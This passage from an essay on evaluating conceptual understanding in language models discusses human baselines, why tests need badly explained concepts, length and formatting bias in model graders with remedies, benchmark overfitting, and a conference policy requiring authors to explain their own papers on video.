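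The people compared with the model should both explain each concept and use it, because the question is how often someone who can explain a concept can also use it. They need the same instructions and examples as the model, or the comparison will favour one side. The choice of people also matters, because almost any model would look good next to online workers who have never heard of an equilibrium.

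Human scores can also show that a test is bad. Cronbach and Meehl describe a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, whose developers checked that churchgoers scored differently from other people. If the two groups had scored alike, the questionnaire would have been in serious doubt. Students who have taken a game theory course should likewise score higher on a test of the subject than students who haven't. A test that passes this check may still not work for models.

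### Why the test needs bad explanations

To find out whether good explanations predict good use of a concept, a tester also has to measure how well the model uses concepts it has explained badly. In the study by Mancoridis and colleagues, only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong. With so few cases, chance alone can move the observed success rate by about 27 percentage points in either direction, so a comparison with correct definitions would reveal only a very large difference.

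In an invented example, two models each explain 100 concepts, 50 well and 50 badly, and then answer one application question on each concept. This gives enough good and bad explanations to compare.

| | Correct use after a good explanation | Correct use after a bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Model B | 40 of 50 (80%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

Model A's explanations are almost no help in predicting which concepts it can use. It uses 80% of the concepts it explains well correctly, compared with 79% of all the concepts, so the likelihood ratio of a good explanation is about 1.06. A tester who looked only at the well-explained concepts would see 80% for both models and might conclude that their explanations are equally informative. Model A can use most of the concepts it explains badly, much like the mechanic who hears that a fuel pump is failing, but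 anyone who wants to know which concepts it can use has to test them directly.

Model B uses 55% of the concepts correctly, and its explanations help show which ones. A good explanation raises the expected success rate from 55% to 80%, and a bad one lowers it to 30%. The likelihood ratio of a good explanation is about 3.3. That is useful evidence, but not enough for a doctor to rely on, because one in five good explanations is followed by a mistake.

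With 50 concepts in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 16 points for Model A and 17 for Model B. Model B's difference of 50 points is clearly real, but Model A's difference of 2 points is compatible with anything from −14 to 18, so the tester can't rule out a modest link. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 500 concepts in each group.

Even Model B's result doesn't show that it uses its explanations, or that one ability produces the other. A model may both explain and use a concept better when people have written more about it. A tester can check this by comparing concepts that appear about equally often in print. If better explanations no longer go with better use among those concepts, the good explanations were mainly a sign of how familiar the concept was. They would still help predict success on similar concepts, but no more than a count of web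 pages about each concept would.

A useful test has to include concepts that the model often explains badly, such as obscure ones. It can also replace pass-or-fail grades with a finer scale, so that a definition of a sonnet that leaves out the metre scores between a complete definition and nonsense. But results for obscure concepts may not carry over to familiar ones, and finer grades depend more on the grader's judgment.

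### Graders who reward length and style

A test that uses explanations as evidence needs a way to grade them. Human readers tend to favour longer explanations, and developers often use models as graders because experts are slow and expensive. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five such models on pairs of answers that should have tied. Some pairs had the same content, but one answer used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. In other pairs, one answer was padded to nearly three times the length. A score of 1 means the grader always preferred the formatted or longer answer, 0 means it had no preference, and a negative score means it preferred the plain or shorter one.

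| Grader | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatted pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every grader except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The sample is small, but the difference is large. Content also affected the graders' choices. When the shorter answer was incomplete because it had been cut off, they chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

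A biased grader can seem accurate if the longer or fuller answers are usually right. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied graders that compare two answers about a picture and tend to prefer the more informative one. In the original data, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, and the graders were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to just above guessing. A grader of explanations therefore needs to be tested on a set in which half of the longer explanations are wrong.

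One remedy is a checklist that experts write before anyone sees the explanations. For a Shakespearean sonnet, it would include the rhyme scheme and the metre, and extra paragraphs would not raise the score. Soumik had graders score five general criteria, reason step by step and judge each pair in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points, to 69.5%, but human preferences are a doubtful target if people also favour length and style. A checklist of facts is probably better than general criteria such as clarity. In the mathematics experiment by Chandak and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the true verdicts rose from 0.72 to 0.98 when it had the reference answer.

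Another remedy is to plant errors. The tester takes correct explanations, inserts one mistake into half of them, and counts how many mistakes the grader catches and how many correct explanations it rejects. Some types of mistake are harder to catch than others. According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, models detect terms used in the wrong context but often miss the absence of a necessary condition, and they reject some correct definitions. A grader may therefore catch every misused term and still pass an explanation of preeclampsia that leaves out high blood pressure.

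A tester can also try to remove the style. In blind rewriting, an editor who doesn't know where the explanations came from puts them all into plain prose of about the same length, and the grader sees only these versions. Soumik didn't test this method. An editor who knows the subject may correct a mistake or fill a gap without noticing, as models do when they check proofs. The tester can check for this by planting errors before the rewriting and counting how many remain. Asking every model and person for 150 words without headings would take less work and remove some of the difference in style.

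### What careful design can't fix

Once a test is well known, developers can train models on questions like it. A model trained on thousands of definitions, each followed by examples to classify, will probably do better on a test in that format, even if its developers never saw the actual questions. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen without cheating. Researchers keep the training methods that raise scores on popular benchmarks, so the methods gradually come to suit those benchmarks.

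A score can still be informative after practice. Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching for intelligence tests. If coaching also improves a pupil's schoolwork, the higher score reflects a real improvement, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of intelligence. Similarly, if a model has practised classifying haiku, a tester can ask it to repair a broken haiku or explain to a student why a particular line fails. If it gets better at those tasks as well, the practice taught it something about haiku. But developers can train for each new task that researchers publish, so no fixed test stays informative indefinitely.

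No test design, including a keystone set, can guarantee that the questions cover every way a model might misunderstand a concept. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, so they can't be sure that a case is new to the model.

A test can't settle what "understanding" should mean. Cronbach and Meehl observe that someone who rejects a theory can't accept a validation based on it. If one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggression and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence may convince one but not the other that a test measures aggression. Similarly, a philosopher who, like Cheryl Chen, thinks understanding requires being embedded in the world could accept all of a model's scores on a test of explaining and applying and still deny that the model understands.

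### Authors who have to explain their own papers

The same problem now arises with people who use AI. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or the field. A correct proof used to be strong evidence that its authors understood it, because few people could have written it otherwise. A proof today may be just as good, but someone without that understanding is more likely to be able to submit it, so the likelihood ratio has fallen.

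For its 2027 meeting, STOC requires a 20- to 30-minute video with each paper, in which an author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must appear on screen and give the talk themselves, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't judge how polished the video is, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The organisers describe the new rules as experiments.

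The video separates explaining from producing, and it is probably better evidence about a person than the same talk would be about a model, since people's abilities tend to go together. But the author still doesn't have to apply the explanation. The instructions don't mention live questions, which Turing's examiner would have interrupted to ask, and a recording doesn't show whether the author worked out the explanation or learned it from a script that a model wrote.

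Live questioning would take time, but perhaps a manageable amount. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If each paper's authors spent ten minutes answering questions from two of the 99 committee members, each member would spend between five and six hours on questioning, not counting preparation. Questioning authors only when their paper is close to acceptance would take much less time.

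Good questions about a proof would change something in it. Trifonov and Levit (2026) argue in *The generative paradox* that a polished product doesn't show what its author can do without help, and that the way to find out is to test the author without it. In their example, a student who has proved with AI's guidance that the square root of 2 is irrational must then explain, without help, why the same argument doesn't prove that the square root of 4 is irrational. The usual proof assumes that √2 is a fraction in lowest terms and shows that its numerator and denominator must both be even, which is impossible. For √4, the numerator must still be even but the denominator need not be, so there is no contradiction. A student who has only memorised the proof may well repeat it with a 4 in place of the 2.
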